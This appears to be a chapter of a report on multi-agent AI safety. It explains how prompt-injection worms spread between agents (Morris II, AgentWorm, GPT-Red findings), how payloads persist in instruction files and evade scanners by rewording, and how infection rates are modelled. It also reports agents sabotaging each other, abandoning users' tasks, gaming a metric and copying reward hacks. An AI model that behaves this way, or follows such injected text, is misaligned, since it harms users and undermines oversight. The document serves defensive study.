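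Training with simulated traitors can also teach the wrong lesson. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that an attacker rewarded only for its partner's failure may sabotage the game, even at its own expense. A robot whose partner always drops the box learns to work alone, but this doesn't test whether it can cope with an honest partner that lifts in an unusual way. The paper's method, rational policy gradient, keeps simulated attackers from acting against their own interests in the game. Since a real traitor may act against its own interests, a team should train with both kinds of attacker.

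### Agents with conflicting goals

Agents that work properly can also act against each other without an attacker. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with its Claude models. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours per run.

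All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and the agents began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised harmful code as another agent's. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the rest or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although the agents had sometimes locked each other out first. In many of the truces, agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene.

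A truce between agents can still leave a user's task undone. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to keep whichever version ran fastest, and the agents with slower versions gave up the task their users had set. One agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its own version.

The three agents were copies of the same model with administrator rights, so the figures may not apply to groups of different models or to agents with fewer permissions. The experiment suggests that someone who can assign a task to one agent could easily start a conflict by asking for something incompatible with another agent's task, though nobody appears to have tested this attack.

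In a different experiment, three to eight Claude agents sold goods in a simulated market. They used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny, even when they could not message each other.

### What a good average score hides

KataGo had an excellent record when Wang and colleagues attacked it, because ordinary opponents don't build rings. In a team, even a record that includes a traitor can mislead. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, studied teams in which a compromised member can secretly replace its assigned action. Let v* be the best return that any policy could guarantee against such a member, W the return that the team's current policy guarantees, and m the average return that it actually earns. The shortfall in security is then:

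v* − W = (v* − m) + (m − W)

The team can learn m from its records but not W, because W depends on attacks that haven't happened. Suppose a team can take route A or route B, and a compromised member could cause a crash on only one of them. So far that member has behaved well, so both routes have always scored 1. The records would look the same whichever route was dangerous, so no method of learning from them can do better than guess. Sun and Wang prove that collecting more data of the same kind can't remove this problem. It shrinks only if the attacks in the data are close to the worst possible, so testers have good reason to train strong attackers themselves.

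A team's score can rise while the team becomes less safe. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives conditions under which uncompromised members compensate for a compromised one. Suppose two robots share a limit on total collision risk. The compromised robot speeds up and makes five more deliveries an hour, while the other slows down to keep the team within the limit and makes three fewer. The team makes two more deliveries an hour and its total risk looks normal, but one robot is driving dangerously. The operator would notice only by recording each robot's risk separately.

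### What to test before learners share an environment

Testing each learner alone isn't enough, because safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns. For learners that compete, the main test is to freeze each one and train attackers against it, giving the frozen learner the same search or reasoning budget it will have in deployment. The tester should record how often the attackers win and how much computation they need. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the learner is secure, since a better attacker may exist.

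After every repair, the tester should train new attackers, starting some of them from an early stage of training. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack that way, while attackers that started from a finished ring attack kept finding more ring attacks. If training takes too much compute, the tester can search directly for situations in which a policy fails. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that does this without training an attacker.

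For a cooperative team, the tester should compromise each member in turn and report the worst result, not the average. Larkfield could secretly tell one of its four coding agents to make a release fail through ordinary-looking code changes, and see whether the others notice. It should then repeat the test with each of the other agents, including the reviewer.

Larkfield should also give two agents incompatible tasks in a copy of the repository and check whether they stop and ask a person. None of the four agents needs permission to disable another's account or shut down its work, so the company can remove those rights before the test begins.

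## Tracing how an injected instruction spreads between language-model agents

Agents that work on the same files can obstruct each other even without communicating. When agents read each other's text, an injected instruction can also spread between them by telling each agent that reads it to repeat it to others. An agent is infected if it follows the injected instruction and passes it on. If every agent that receives the instruction passes it on, the attack is a worm, named after the programs that copy themselves from computer to computer.

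### The stages of an infection

Suppose a fraudster complains to Larkfield's chatbot about a failed payment and adds a paragraph that looks like a note for developers. The paragraph reaches the planner agent in a bug ticket. This is the entry stage, which requires only that an outsider can write something an agent will read.

The planner must then adopt the paragraph, which means treating it as part of its job. The text doesn't have to look like a command from the user. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of an agent called Bob that received setup steps from an infected agent called Alice. In its reasoning, Bob wrote that it needed to update its instruction file and run a registration step because Alice had asked it to. Bob had no rule against changing its own instructions when another member of the chat suggested it.

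An adopted instruction normally disappears when the session ends. To last longer, it has to go into storage, such as a memory file, and a later session has to load it again. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the dangerous pattern as three events in a fixed order:

W(f, t₁) → R(f, t₂) → A(t₃), with t₁ < t₂ < t₃

Here f is a file or memory entry, W is a write that puts attacker-influenced text into f, R is a later read that shows f to a model, and A is a risky action by that model, such as sending a message or running a program. A poisoned file cannot lead to A unless a model reads it. Zha and Wang therefore argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems, whereas conventional security treats writing as the main threat to integrity.

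Next, the infected agent has to copy the instruction into something another agent reads. Larkfield's planner might put it in the task description it sends to a programmer. Agents often summarise or reword what they pass on, so too little of the instruction may survive for the next agent to act on it.

In the last stage, an agent with more privileges than the one the attacker first reached acts on the instruction. If only Larkfield's reviewer can release code, the fraudster has to get the instruction to the reviewer, and the reviewer must be able to act on it without a person's approval.

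An infection can skip some of these stages. Zha and Wang tested their worm on one agent platform with different permissions switched off. The infection lasted but did not spread when the agent could not send messages, and it spread but did not last when the agent could not write files. Removing both permissions stopped the infection but also kept the agent from doing its normal work.

### Why a trusted agent misuses its authority

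Permission systems usually check which program is requesting a tool. When Larkfield's reviewer requests to release code, the system checks that the reviewer has that right, but not whether the request originated in a customer's complaint. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

Language models are especially prone to following injected instructions. Software may label a passage as coming from a colleague or a web page, but the label is just more text in the prompt, and its effect depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that checking a caller's identity doesn't help either, because the injected instruction runs inside a session that has already passed the check.

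Attackers can also exploit a division of labour that designers often introduce for safety. A company might let one agent read the web but not run programs, and let another do the reverse. If the second agent acts on the first one's messages, an attacker who controls a web page can use both agents' abilities. In a test by Zha and Wang, an infected agent that could only handle files and send messages passed the instruction to an agent with command-line and network access, which then carried out the attacker's actions under its own permissions.

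### Retrieval stores and messages

The first well-known worm of this kind, Morris II, appeared in 2024. Its name refers to the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. Morris II attacked email assistants that used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. As Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* recounts, the attack proceeded like this:

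1. The attacker sends an email containing the injection, and the assistant saves it in its store.
2. A later request causes the search to retrieve that email.
3. The model, GPT-4 or Gemini Pro, follows the injection and writes a reply that contains both the user's private data and the injection.
4. The recipient's assistant saves the reply in its own store, where the process can start again.

This route works only if the assistant's search returns the poisoned email, so the attacker has to write one that seems relevant to many requests. Zhang and colleagues add that the infection stops when the search no longer returns that email, since the assistant's own instructions haven't changed. In a second version, the researchers who built the worm hid the injection in an image, which made the assistant forward the message. According to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative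 AI systems*, the team also used LLaVA, an open model that reads images. All of this took place in a laboratory, as Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* notes.

Later in 2024, in *Prompt Infection*, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari studied the more direct route, messages between agents working on the same task. Their injection had separate parts that overrode the agent's original task, stated the attacker's task, collected data and told the agent to copy the whole text into its output. An agent that read an infected document would pass the injection to the next agent, and each could add its private data. An agent with the right tools could then send the collected data to the attacker. The injection also spread in teams where agents did not see all of each other's messages.

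Both experiments used models that are now well out of date, so their results are weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed today. They did show that a single injection can carry instructions for copying itself, and that it can spread between agents without a shared data store or a shared chat.

### Orchestrators that act on a report

In many agent teams, one agent, the orchestrator, divides up the work, reads its subordinates' reports and decides what happens next. An attacker can exploit the orchestrator through a subordinate that behaves properly.

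Suppose a subordinate agent opens a file containing a fake error message, which says that the file can be read only after running a certain program. The subordinate accurately reports the message to the orchestrator without running the program. To finish the task, the orchestrator tells another agent to run it. That agent treats this as a normal request from its superior and runs the attacker's program on the user's computer, although no single agent has clearly made a mistake.

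Harold Triedman, Rishi Jha and Vitaly Shmatikov tested such attacks in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025). With GPT-4o, malicious web content got the agents to run the attacker's code in 58–90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. For some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attack succeeded every time. The attacks could succeed even when the individual agents resisted ordinary prompt injection or refused to perform harmful actions.

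GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. Even so, testers can't establish that a team of agents is safe by injecting instructions into each agent separately. An injection that spreads this way also doesn't need to copy itself, because a single accurate report can carry it to the most privileged agent in the team.

### Configuration files and skills

Zhang and colleagues moved from experimental assistants to OpenClaw, a widely used platform. People run OpenClaw agents on their own computers, connect them to messaging services and let them use files, a browser and a command line. By the project's count, over 40,000 agents were active in April 2026. At the start of every session, each agent loads a set of plain-text files, including AGENTS.md, which contains its working rules. Users can add skills, which are packages of instructions and code from a public marketplace.

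The worm AgentWorm gets an agent to add a startup step and a rule to AGENTS.md. The startup step carries out the attacker's task in each new session, and the rule makes the agent attach the infection to its normal activity in group chats. Once the text is there, the attacker no longer has to persuade the agent, because the platform treats the file as the agent's own instructions.

Infected agents spread the infection by posting a link to the attacker's web page, recommending a malicious skill, or sending the text directly and asking the recipient to adopt it. In the log with Alice and Bob, Bob changed its instruction file 25 seconds after Alice's message. When Carol joined the chat, Bob sent Carol the same instructions, less than two minutes after receiving them.

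The team ran 2,250 trials with five models and three kinds of payload: collecting information about the computer, using up its resources, and fetching further orders from a web address. A trial succeeded only if the agent stored the infection, carried out the payload after a restart and passed the infection on. Each of the 15 route results below comes from 150 trials:

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
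|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most successful route overall, probably because installing a skill normally involves following its setup instructions. GLM-5 rejected most direct requests but accepted nearly all of those that came through a skill. However, the experimenters had installed the malicious skills beforehand, so the 82% may overstate this route's success by not accounting for agents that would have refused to install one.

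Repeated attempts also raised the attack's success rate. An infected agent could talk to its target for up to eight turns and make three separate attempts. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 54% of first attempts succeeded, and the total after three was 78%. If the attempts had been independent, the total would have been about 90%, so a target that resisted once was more likely to resist again. A test that tries each injection only once would still seriously underestimate the risk.

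An infection can spread even when the payload is blocked. Kimi-K2.5 stored the infection in 65% of trials, carried out the payload in 48% and passed the infection on in 55%. All three happened in 40% of trials, so in 15% the agent spread the infection without completing both of the other steps. Most of these agents had presumably stored the infection and then refused to run the attacker's command. A monitor that watched only for harmful commands would have missed them.

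Agents never removed the infection themselves. In all 90 further trials, it was still in the file after five restarts. Agents carried out the payload again in 78–90% of restarts, depending on the route.

The team also followed the worm through chains of up to five hops between agents. The average chain was 4.8 hops long for skills, 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for direct messages. A link or a skill delivers the same text to every agent, but an agent that writes the message itself may change it. A "coordinator directive" could turn into a "peer suggestion" after a few hops, and other instructions became vaguer. To correct such changes, the worm's instructions told the sender to compare the recipient's file with the original, word by word.

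These experiments ran real OpenClaw software, and the team confirmed that payloads had run by checking for the files they left behind. But the agents communicated through a simulated channel in a private network, and the researchers infected the first one by hand. Real chats contain more messages and include people who might notice a strange request. None of the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the figures may not apply to the strongest models. The experiments are good evidence that every stage can work on a real platform, but weaker evidence of how often it would.

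### Worms that cross between platforms

Zhang and colleagues tested whether switching platforms would protect against their worm, written for OpenClaw's files, by adapting it to Hermes Agent, a separately developed platform. Hermes scans skills for dangerous commands and loads a skill's full text only when the agent needs it. The scanner blocked the original payloads in every attempt, but reworded versions passed. With Minimax-M2.5, Hermes's extra barriers reduced the attack's success rate to 57% over 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw.

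Zha and Wang let one infection pass between different platforms. They wrote a program that reads a platform's source code and lists the places where stored text can enter the model's prompt. It found 31 such places on three platforms, which the paper calls A, B and C because their developers were still fixing the flaws.

The best targets were files that an agent reads on a schedule, for example to check for tasks. An instruction written to such a file stays there, and the agent is guaranteed to read it later. If the scheduled session can also post in a chat, the infected agent spreads the instruction without anyone opening a message or typing a request. The main limit on spread is then how often the agent runs this check.

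Of the 31 places, 26 fed into the user prompt, which carries requests, and five fed into the system prompt, which holds general instructions. Models followed the injected text more often when it was in the user prompt, so a scheduled task list may be a more attractive target than a file describing the agent's identity.

To write injections that would survive rewording, the researchers used one model to draft candidates, a second to summarise them as an agent would, and a third to judge whether the summary would still work. This made the instructions to store and pass on the text more likely to survive, although exact names and phrases could still get lost. The worm completed three-hop chains on each platform and one three-hop chain across platforms.

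The two models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, complied in 100% of cases. Both are old, and the paper withholds many detailed measurements, so it shows that an infection can cross between platforms that share a chat but can't be used to estimate how often this would happen. A map like Larkfield's should include a shared chat with another company's agents as a path, even when the two companies use different software.

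### When an agent resists changing its memory

Results differ most at the storage stage. Agents on OpenClaw wrote the infection to their own instruction file in 64–96% of trials, depending on the model. But it is difficult to get the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to overwrite their memory files through untrusted outside content, at least with models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A malicious instruction already in those files can still influence the current session and later ones.

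In the AgentWorm test, another agent argued for the change in a conversation, over several attempts, on a platform where agents routinely edit their own rules. A coding agent that reads an instruction in a document has less reason to change its memory file. The tests also used different models, so the results can't show how much of the gap is due to the platform.

Memory systems that collect facts or past conversations are easier to attack than instruction files because they routinely save new text. The attacks in *Trojan Hippo Bench* used this kind of memory. Some systems also write summaries automatically, so the model never explicitly chooses whether to store a particular instruction. A low rate of overwritten instruction files is therefore weak evidence that an attacker would struggle to add an entry to a searchable store.

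A tester should measure how often outside content gets into memory separately from what happens once it is there. The second measurement matters even if the agent never writes the injection itself. For example, a Larkfield programmer might download a code repository that already contains an instruction file for coding agents. If an agent loads that file at startup, the attacker has skipped the difficult stage of getting the agent to write the injection into memory.

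### What GPT-Red found

OpenAI disclosed that its own models could be made to copy injections. It found this using GPT-Red, an attacking model that it trains to send a prompt to a target, observe the response and try again. OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to make later models more resistant. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the finding to 27 June and its publication to 25 September 2026.

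The researchers had set copying as a goal. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese news report that quotes the disclosure at length, an attack had to make the target perform a task and also repeat the injection somewhere others could read it. The researchers were therefore looking for a known danger, and their results do not show that models start copying injections without being attacked.

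In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email and book a training session. The email contained an instruction to reply in Spanish and to quote the whole message at the end, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant complied, and its reply carried the instruction to the recipient. Quoting an earlier email is normal, so the copying itself would attract little attention.

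Other attacks did more damage in the simulation. A fake system warning in a dataset led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. A fake note about shortening the conversation led an agent to remove a security scan from a build script. In a test on Slack, a workplace chat service, a series of apparently related messages gradually drew an agent away from its task until it sent tokens of recognition to people the attacker had chosen and reposted the injection.

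In the email and file tests, the target was an experimental model based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the attacker was built on the same model. In the Slack test, the target was GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 running in Codex found the attack. These models are much newer than those in the 2024 experiments, so the basic weakness has persisted through several generations of safety training. But Cross and CBINEWS don't report success rates, and Cross points out that the examples show one agent reproducing an injection, not a chain of agents infecting each other.

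### Whether any worm has spread in real use

There appears to be no documented case of a self-copying injection spreading between agents in real use. Morris II, AgentWorm and the cross-platform worm spread only among agents the researchers controlled. OpenAI's examples involved simulated tools, and CBINEWS reports that the company had found no sign of such attacks outside training.

华尔街见闻 states in the headline of *OpenAI自曝：AI模型或已在全网秘密植入自我复制提示词，训练已被迫叫停* that AI models may have secretly planted self-copying prompts across the web. The article bases this on a second-hand remark on television and the same OpenAI disclosure, which concerned training environments. Neither is evidence of a worm on the open web.

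The absence of a known case is only moderately reassuring, because few companies keep the records that would reveal one. Commercial products have already had flaws that allowed the first stage. Cross describes three in Salesforce's Agentforce, which the security firm Zenity Labs disclosed in September 2026. An attacker could hijack an agent and steal customer data by entering an injection in a sales enquiry form, without anyone clicking on anything. Salesforce had fixed all three flaws by 19 August. These attacks did not copy themselves, but a worm could enter a company in the same way.

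### What an investigator should look for

An infection can leave evidence at each stage, although any single sign may have an innocent explanation:

| Stage | Possible traces |
|---|---|
| Entry | Outside text that reappears, perhaps reworded, in tickets, memories or messages between agents |
| Adoption | An action that the user's task did not require, soon after the agent read outside content |
| Storage | New startup steps, messaging rules, skills or memory entries that no person requested |
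| Copying | Replies that quote whole messages without need; similar setup advice to every newcomer; messages sent during scheduled sessions without a user's request |
| Privileged action | The same command or web request at every startup; deleted folders; security checks missing from build scripts |

The instruction files are the best place to start, since AgentWorm's changes remained there through every restart. The investigator can compare each file with the last version that a person approved, including any rules for group chats. If the investigator removed a suspicious startup command but left the group-chat rule in place, the agent would look healthy but still spread the infection.

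The investigator can then follow Zha and Wang's sequence of write, read and action both backwards and forwards from a suspicious entry. The logs should show which session wrote the entry and what that session had read beforehand, which leads back towards the original email, web page or skill. They should also show every later session that loaded the entry, what those sessions sent, and which other agents received it, so that the investigator can check each recipient in the same way.

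Tracing an injected instruction between agents requires logs that record what went into each model's prompt as well as which tools it used. If an orchestrator were hijacked, the tool log would show a permitted agent running a program at the orchestrator's request. Only the subordinate's report would connect the program to a malicious file.

Searching for the exact words of a known injection will find infections that spread through a fixed web page or skill, but may miss those that agents have reworded. To find those, the investigator should search for what the worm needs to continue, such as a request to change a startup file or to pass instructions to new members. At Larkfield, that search would start with the bug tickets, which a customer's text can reach, and the instruction files in the code repository, which all four coding agents may load.

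## Estimating how far an infection will spread

A company can use logs to trace where an infection has been, but to prepare for one, it also needs to know whether an infected agent would infect only one or two others or most of the system. Epidemiologists answer this question about diseases with the reproduction number, the average number of others that one infected individual infects while nearly everyone else is still healthy.

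### The reproduction number

For agents, the reproduction number R is:

R = contacts per infected agent × chance of infection per contact

A contact is another agent that reads something the infected agent wrote. Only contacts made while the agent is still infected count.

Suppose an infected agent reaches 8 others and has a 0.2 chance of infecting each one, so R is 1.6. The first infected agent infects 1.6 others on average, those infect 2.56, and the tenth generation has about 110. If R were 0.8, each generation would be smaller than the last, and the outbreak would infect five agents on average, including the first.

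Making a share v of the agents immune lowers R to 1.6 × (1 − v). R is below 1 when v is more than 1 − 1/1.6, or 37.5%, so a company can stop the infection from growing without protecting every agent. It could also clean infected agents twice as quickly, which would halve the contacts each one makes while infected and lower R to 0.8.

An R above 1 makes a large outbreak possible but not certain. In the example, the first agent has a 17% chance of infecting nobody (0.8⁸), and the infection has about a 30% chance of dying out by itself. These chances offer little protection if the attacker can try again.

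### Where the simple formula goes wrong

Using the average number of contacts can underestimate spread when a few agents are very well connected. Suppose 900 agents have 2 contacts each and 100 have 62, for an average of 8. With a 5% chance of infection per contact, the formula gives an R of 0.4. But well-connected agents are more likely to catch the infection. An agent at the end of a randomly chosen link has 48.5 contacts on average, one of which is the agent that infected it. The other 47.5 give an R of about 2.4, so the infection grows.

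The analyst also needs separate figures for agents with different jobs. Suppose an infected planner infects three programmers on average, and an infected programmer infects 0.4 planners and no other programmers. The number of newly infected agents then grows by a factor of 1.2 every two steps, so R is √1.2, or about 1.1. In the general method, described by Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, the analyst makes a matrix of how many agents of each type one infected agent of each type infects. R is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the long-run growth factor per step. The method also works for a system that mixes models.

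Multiplying the number of messages an infected agent sends by the chance that each succeeds overestimates R when several messages go to the same agent. If an infected agent sends four messages to each of two agents, and every message has an independent 20% chance of success, each recipient has a 59% chance of being infected. R is then 1.18, whereas multiplying eight messages by 20% gives 1.6. Even 1.18 may be too high, because in the AgentWorm experiments an agent that resisted once was more likely to resist again.

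The chance of infection can also change as agents reword the instruction, so a rate measured on the first hop may not hold on the fifth.

### Agent Smith and the million agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gave the best-known early estimate. It simulated agents that chatted in random pairs. In each round, half of the agents picked an image from their albums and asked their partner about it, and the software saved the image to the partner's album. The attacker's image had tiny alterations that made agents likely to pick it and then produce a harmful question or answer.

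If c is the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that a carrier infects the agent it questions, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, then:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term is halved because an agent asks the question in only half of its chats. A carrier keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average and asks questions in half of them, so R is β/(2γ). The infection therefore dies out if β ≤ 2γ. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, R is 4 and the infection settles at 75% of agents.

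In tests with 256 agents, nearly all were producing the harmful text by round 24. Agents recovered when their albums filled up and new images pushed out the attacker's, so smaller albums slowed the spread. In one version of the attack, cutting the album from ten images to two lowered the share of misbehaving agents at round 16 from 78% to 54%.

The paper is famous for an experiment that infected a million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. The caption for this result describes a single infected agent at the start, but according to the methods section, the team put the image in 1,024 albums to save computation. By the paper's formula, starting from one agent would have taken at least 14 more rounds. The main result still holds, since the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents.

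The agents in the main tests all used LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, and the software copied the image automatically. The results are therefore weak evidence about current agents that choose what to store and pass on.

### Ideas that agents persuade each other to adopt

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) studies agents that make this choice. A mind virus is an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose Claude models were among those tested.

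In the first experiment, six coding agents shared a project for 30 turns each. One had a system prompt that promoted an ideology, and it could only send direct messages. At the end, the software warned the other agents that it was about to wipe their context and asked them to save what mattered to them. An agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology. The team had another model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite the ideological prompts over about nine generations, keeping the ones that spread best.

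The team compared two layouts. In one, the infected agent could message all the others. In the other, it could message only one agent, which could then message the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the ideology in the second layout, because it usually failed to spread past the agent in the middle. The team had developed the prompts in the first layout, so prompts designed for two hops might have spread the ideology further.

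Harmful ideologies spread less well than benign ones. Concern for whales or for AI welfare spread among agents running most of the models. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The team had tuned the harmful prompts on Gemini 3 Flash, which may have made the other models look more resistant than they are.

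Infected Gemini agents sometimes abandoned their tasks, added the ideology to startup files and discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. More serious actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent a request to the cloud service that hosted its sandbox.

### Chains of agents that forget each conversation

The second experiment is more useful for estimating R. Two agents met, took ten turns each and then lost their conversation, keeping only their files. Each agent that was still infected then met new agents. If a share p of these meetings produces a new infected agent, the infection grows when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others.

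Ideologies often changed as they spread. A message about American dominance turned into one about depending on a particular type of computer system, and a message about AI rights kept its ritual of passing something on but lost its content about rights. The infection rate didn't fall as the original content faded. A company should therefore estimate separately how far an instruction spreads and how far the attacker's goal survives.

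The payloads that lasted longest included an instruction for agents to copy them word for word. The team used this method to develop four payloads that carried actions: advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly altering a programming tool, deleting a user's files, and running an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread through chains of Claude Haiku 4.5 and of Gemini 3 Flash, at a fairly steady rate after a small drop at the second hop. A payload for stealing secrets failed completely on Haiku.

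Some payloads also became more infectious over 20 hops. The versions that infected more agents than the originals included some that had gained a list of earlier agents' names or softer wording. An R measured at the start of an outbreak can therefore be too low.

Most infections depended on an identity file, which describes the agent's character and goals. The software adds this file to the system prompt in every session, and the agent can edit it. The table shows what happened when infected agents met new ones:

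| Where the instruction was stored | Share of new infections | Infected the next agent | Didn't pass it on | Other agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file, planted by the team | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Identity file, edited by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Averaging the last two rows, weighted by how common each was, gives a p of about 50%, so this infection would grow if each infected agent met more than two others. If agents could write only to ordinary files, each infected agent would have to meet about six others for the infection to grow.

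Susceptibility also varied by model, and capability alone did not explain the differences. Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action payloads. Even when the team put one in its identity file, Sonnet deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but less so when its identity file was nearly empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, although it had resisted the AI-dominance ideology in the coding experiment.

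Agents without tasks were easier to infect than agents with tasks. Tasks limited the spread mainly because infected agents kept working on them and failed to pass the instruction on. Agents were also more suspicious when the prompt described the other agent as a contact on a social network.

### A warning that stopped the spread

The most effective protection was a single paragraph at the end of the identity file. In it, the agent was told that some agents carried self-spreading patterns of thought, which it should recognise and help to stop. The agent was also told to treat a request to do something and pass it on to the next agent as a mind virus, and to refuse it.

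This made agents almost completely immune. Some even persuaded the infected agent to remove the instruction from its own identity file.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to defeat the warning. They tested more than 150 new payloads on Haiku 4.5 over 15 generations. The model writing the payloads had access to the full conversations, which showed why earlier ones had failed. No payload spread beyond one hop. The most successful one infected the first agent about 5% of the time by presenting its instruction as routine maintenance advice.

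This is better evidence than a test with fixed attacks, but it covers only one target model and one method of writing payloads. The team didn't try combining a payload with a jailbreak that makes the agent ignore its system prompt. The warning also works by drawing the agent's attention to requests to copy something, so it may not help against an influence that spreads without such a request.

### Estimates from a social network for agents

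The same team looked for mind viruses on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They started with 1.4 million posts, removed a large spam campaign, and found about 2,000 posts by roughly 400 authors that seemed designed to spread themselves.

In the largest of the clusters that first looked like outbreaks, posts asked agents to advertise a forum and to include the same request in everything they wrote. Seven accounts posting at regular intervals produced most of the messages. A few other agents joined in, but the team found no sign that anyone had picked up the idea from them, and activity stopped soon after the seven accounts did. A rise in the number of copies can therefore be misleading if one source keeps producing them, because R counts only copies that lead to further copies.

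Attacks developed on a local imitation of Moltbook also failed to infect a second agent through posts alone. The only partial success used an installation script that overwrote the agent's identity file. With Gemini 3 Flash, this attack completed one hop about 60% of the time, but the team didn't test longer chains.

### Bias that spreads without being mentioned

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested an influence that doesn't name its target. Like subliminal learning, it uses apparently unrelated data, but it works through prompts instead of training.

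Researchers tried each three-digit number in a model's system prompt to see which ones changed the animal it named as its favourite. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to love 613 made it more likely to name the lion. The researchers then told the first of six agents in a chain to love that number and spread its enthusiasm. All six became more likely than usual to name the lion, even though the researchers had discarded the few conversations that mentioned lions. The same method could make later agents less truthful on a test about common misconceptions.

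The effect weakened at every hop. Random numbers also made agents more likely to choose lions, so part of the increase came from the conversation itself rather than the specific number. The link between a number and an animal is specific to each model, so a different model might pass on the number without acquiring the preference.

R doesn't suit this kind of spread, because an agent can be slightly or strongly biased, not just infected or uninfected. A tester should measure the strength of the bias at each hop. In these chains, the bias weakened with distance, so a single biased agent is more of a danger to its near neighbours than to a large network. Both models tested were small and are now old.

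### Spread that starts without an attacker

An outbreak can also begin when an agent comes up with a bad idea by itself. Reuters reported one such case in September 2026. A swarm of agents used a public programming wiki to share answers and ways to evade restrictions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026).

Wu and colleagues at Tencent proposed a model of such outbreaks with three parts. A mutation is an unsafe plan that an agent develops during ordinary work. Contagion occurs when another agent receives and adopts the plan. Recovery occurs when an agent abandons the plan, or when an operator isolates or resets the agent.

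A mutation that is rare on any one task can still be almost certain to occur across many tasks. If one task in 10,000 produces an unsafe plan, 50,000 independent tasks have a 99% chance of producing at least one. Safer behaviour on ordinary tasks makes outbreaks start less often, but it doesn't lower R. Lowering R requires fewer contacts, agents that reject other agents' unsafe plans, or faster recovery.

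To test the adoption step, the team gave agents 20 tasks in three forms: an ordinary request, a direct request to do something harmful, and a half-finished harmful task with the instruction to continue. The table shows how often agents carried out the harmful action:

| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Half-finished harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
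| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that refuses most harmful requests may therefore still continue harmful work that another agent seems to have started. But we can't use these percentages as the chance of infection in the formula for R. The researchers wrote the unfinished tasks with a modified model, didn't measure whether the agents passed the plan on, and observed no complete outbreak.

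In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tracked reward hacking across 12 networks of 256 agents each. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Each agent could see its six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code.

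Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, a growth factor of about 1.4 per round. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

Copying may not explain all of that growth, since some agents in the networks may have cheated because honest code kept failing. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record.

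Vaid's smaller experiments also show that the chance of infection depends on what agents see. When a shared record marked a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents that saw the rejected code still cheated.

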